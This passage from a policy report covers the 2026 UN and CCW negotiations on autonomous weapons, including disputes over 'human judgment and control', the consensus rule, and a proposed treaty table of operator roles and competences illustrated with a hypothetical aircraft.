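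The position of the word "human" also changed. At the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to attach it to both "judgment" and "control", but delegates quote the adopted phrase as "control and human judgment". Under a literal reading of that phrase, a program that keeps the aircraft inside its boundary could supply the control while a person supplied only the judgment. Italy said that people exercise both "directly or indirectly". France, however, understood the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these systems, so the literal reading is not the only one.

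Sometimes the Chair could not find a verb that delegations would accept. The December draft included a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that states can't use lawfully. He deleted it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the text.

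Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The public record doesn't show who cut which line, because the Chair moved the paragraphs on control to informal evening meetings.

### What states decided in autumn 2026

In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, in a statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), described the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Opponents could not block it because the committee can decide by majority, but the resolution is not binding.

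A vote of this kind commits a government to very little. The UN General Assembly's resolution the previous year reaffirmed that nobody may use weapons that can't comply with IHL. It also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, so governments with different aims could support it. Fewer states have said they would start negotiations based on the expert group's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 before the group's final session, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after it. Seventy of those 76 are parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 members.

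The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after a night of talks. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

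Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal nature. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. States have made modest progress, since the previous mandate was to develop the elements of an instrument and the new one is to develop the instrument itself.

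The roles have not yet been prominent in this work. The conference's president said that the talks would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can be regulated. Even with those answers, a government would not know who must warn the commander about excavators.

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that encouraged clear chains of command and training for people who operate military AI. The declaration isn't binding, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it. REAIM covers more kinds of systems than the CCW, including decision-support software, but it has the same difficulty winning the support of the largest military powers.

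### Where governments disagree

Much of the dispute concerns whether human control is a requirement in its own right or only a means of obeying IHL. The United States has taken the second view. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its argument that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term and that IHL does not require such judgment and control. The United States said states understood such terms differently and the group should spell out existing rules and the measures that help people follow them. It later praised the adopted paragraphs, which tie control and judgement to compliance with IHL. Türkiye said the paragraphs create no new legal standard. Russia considers human control important for compliance but wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

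The ICRC wants a treaty to contain prohibitions and restrictions "additional and complementary to existing IHL". Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control, and that users need a working understanding of the weapon to have that control.

Both views require an operator for the invented aircraft as it stands, because without her it would attack four civilian vehicles per mission. But suppose tests showed that a much better aircraft's attacks were just as lawful without an operator as with one. The ministry could then remove her if control is only a means, but if control is a separate duty, she would have to stay, and somebody would still have to train and examine her.

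States also disagree about how early human control begins. The ICRC considers testing and the other lifecycle requirements essential to making human control meaningful. Stop Killer Robots wanted them to become legal rules, and in March 2026 it asked negotiators to delete wording that separated them from states' legal obligations. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the final report should affect legitimate research, development and industry, or require states to share source code or training data. India also warned against impeding legitimate research. If control begins only when forces use the weapon, the engineers who left excavators out of the training images have no role in it.

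Türkiye reads the report as not requiring constant, direct control after activation, and the December draft would not have required it either. Under that draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A weapon that nobody could contact after launch might therefore have complied if it destroyed itself after an hour. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must "always remain in control", and Maat for Peace, a civil society group, wanted people to be able to intervene immediately. Neither said whether an operator has to look at each target.

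States' positions on binding rules are clearer. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Türkiye said that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Ireland want a treaty negotiated within the CCW. Norway and Switzerland also want binding rules but would combine them with non-binding ones. This combination might suit training standards better than a choice between a treaty and nothing.

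### Why agreement has been slow

Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single government can stop a clause that 127 others accept. Suppose that each of the 128 parties has a 1% chance of finding a particular clause unacceptable, and that they make up their minds independently. The chance that nobody objects is:

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

Three such clauses would all survive about one time in fifty. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments follow their allies and trade concessions. But they show why a detailed text can easily fail under consensus even if nobody is trying to block it. A list of roles with a standard for each would contain dozens of clauses.

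Some governments use the consensus rule to resist a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses states of "weaponizing" the rule. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks while more than 100 states favoured a treaty. Still, talks under the same rule produced the September report, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed as a positive signal in a polarised world. Without the rule, the text would probably have been stronger, but Russia and the United States might not have accepted it.

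Military interests explain why particular governments object. Those that develop autonomous weapons, or expect to need them, have reason to keep their options open. India told the preparatory meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". Al-Monitor (2026) describes geopolitical tension as the background to the talks and mentions that some European states recently withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of threats from Russia. But military need doesn't always lead a government to object. Ukraine is fighting a war in which both sides use drones heavily, yet LB.ua lists it among the states that support or would accept a protocol. In the expert group, Ukrainian diplomats argued for stricter wording on bias than the draft contained.

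International clauses, like national rules, have to cover very different weapons, so some can't be precise. In the final session, according to a UN transcript that is also unofficial, delegations asked how predictable a weapon would have to be. France, Australia and Singapore favoured "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, and Australia added that some of the proposed terms have separate technical meanings.

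This difficulty is real, but it doesn't explain everything that negotiators removed. They removed a duty to review a weapon again after a significant modification, which makes sense for mines, missile defences and aircraft. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. That may be true, but the duty had been in the draft since December.

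Delegations may also lack people who know how operators, testers and commanders work. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have published a count of the engineers or human factors specialists who attended. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament research institute held four workshops before the morning meetings of the final session, and delegates used them to discuss how IHL applies to realistic uses of autonomous weapons. The United States has since proposed subgroups on legal and technical questions. Norway suggested meetings of specialists like those that supported talks on unexploded munitions in the early 2000s. Time is also scarce. Panama, citing Geneva's crowded disarmament calendar, wanted no more than five days of meetings a year if the group was only going to repeat itself.

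More specialists would help states write better clauses on training and supervision, but they could not have saved clauses that a government opposed on principle. The need for consensus and military interests therefore seem the most likely reasons for the cuts made in September. They don't explain as well why even the December draft never specified who must be able to do what. Governments that want a treaty have put most of their effort into prohibitions. In August 2026, the ICRC proposed two new paragraphs, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and the other limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. Neither defined what an operator must be able to do, so a treaty could satisfy its strongest supporters and still let each army decide how competent its operators must be.

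### Whether a treaty should list roles and competences

Austria fears that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and the differences between American, British, Dutch and Chinese rules suggest that this concern is justified. New Zealand argues that a treaty would establish common obligations and standards. A shared list of roles and skills would also help armies that fight together. If a Dutch commander uses an aircraft that a British operator supervises, each needs to know which skills the other has demonstrated. Filling in the list would also show a government whether it had failed to assign anyone to investigate suspect strikes.

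Some practical considerations support Russia's preference for leaving the forms of control to each state. Armed forces divide their work differently, and in a small force the same officer may command the mission and manage updates. A fixed list of roles in a treaty would have the same drawbacks as a detailed national rule, and any single party could block its revision if the treaty kept the CCW's consensus rule. Outsiders would also find it hard to check compliance, since a state that won't share source code is unlikely to share its operators' test results.

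Treaties have dealt with both numerical limits and competences before. Under the technical annex to the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These limits were possible because they apply to one narrow kind of weapon, whereas operators and the systems they supervise vary in more ways than mines do.

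The 1978 convention on the training of merchant seafarers is a closer model. Its code lists what people in each function on a ship must be able to do and how examiners can assess it, while governments run the examinations and issue the certificates. Amendments to its technical rules normally take effect unless a large share of the parties object, so one country can't block them. But the convention doesn't apply to warships, and rival armies don't have the commercial reason that merchant fleets have to recognise each other's certificates.

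A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same division of labour. It would name tasks instead of job titles and require evidence that somebody competent had done them. Each state would then set figures for each weapon. For four of the tasks, it might work like this:

| Task | What the treaty would require | What the national standard would add | For the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
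| Set the mission limits | A named person who can explain where the weapon is likely to be wrong | Course, examination and renewal period | A commander who has passed the planning exercise, including the mission she ought to refuse |
| Supervise the attack, where the weapon needs supervision | A test with realistic errors at a realistic pace | Pass mark for each type of error | 90 seconds per nomination; at most 2 of 20 planted errors missed |
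| Decide whether a modified weapon needs another review | A named person outside the project team | Changes that trigger retesting | A retrained model goes back to the lawyer if any type of error is new or more common |
| Investigate a suspect strike | An investigator from outside the unit, with access to the full log | Deadlines and rules for keeping records | Flight log, screen recording and headquarters log |

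This would be better than leaving everything to national standards, because a government could no longer meet its obligation with a general phrase or a certificate of attendance. It would also be better than a treaty full of numbers, because a ship's missile defence could meet the requirement with a different kind of supervision from the aircraft's. However, the words "where the weapon needs supervision" leave open the dispute about control after activation, and a government could claim that its weapon needs none. No list of competences can settle that question, so states would have to decide it themselves.

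The third row would also meet resistance, because in September states could not agree even on when a modified weapon needs another review. Singapore warns that a premature treaty would have little effect if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. A treaty without them could still guide its members' purchases and training, but it would not apply to many of the people who build and supervise these weapons.

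The expert group can start on the roles before it settles the treaty's legal nature. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to autonomous weapons, and India wants the group to compare how countries carry out the agreed elements. Both countries could begin by explaining how they test operators and who has the authority to fail them. A government can publish this without revealing how many operators failed or what mistakes its weapons make.
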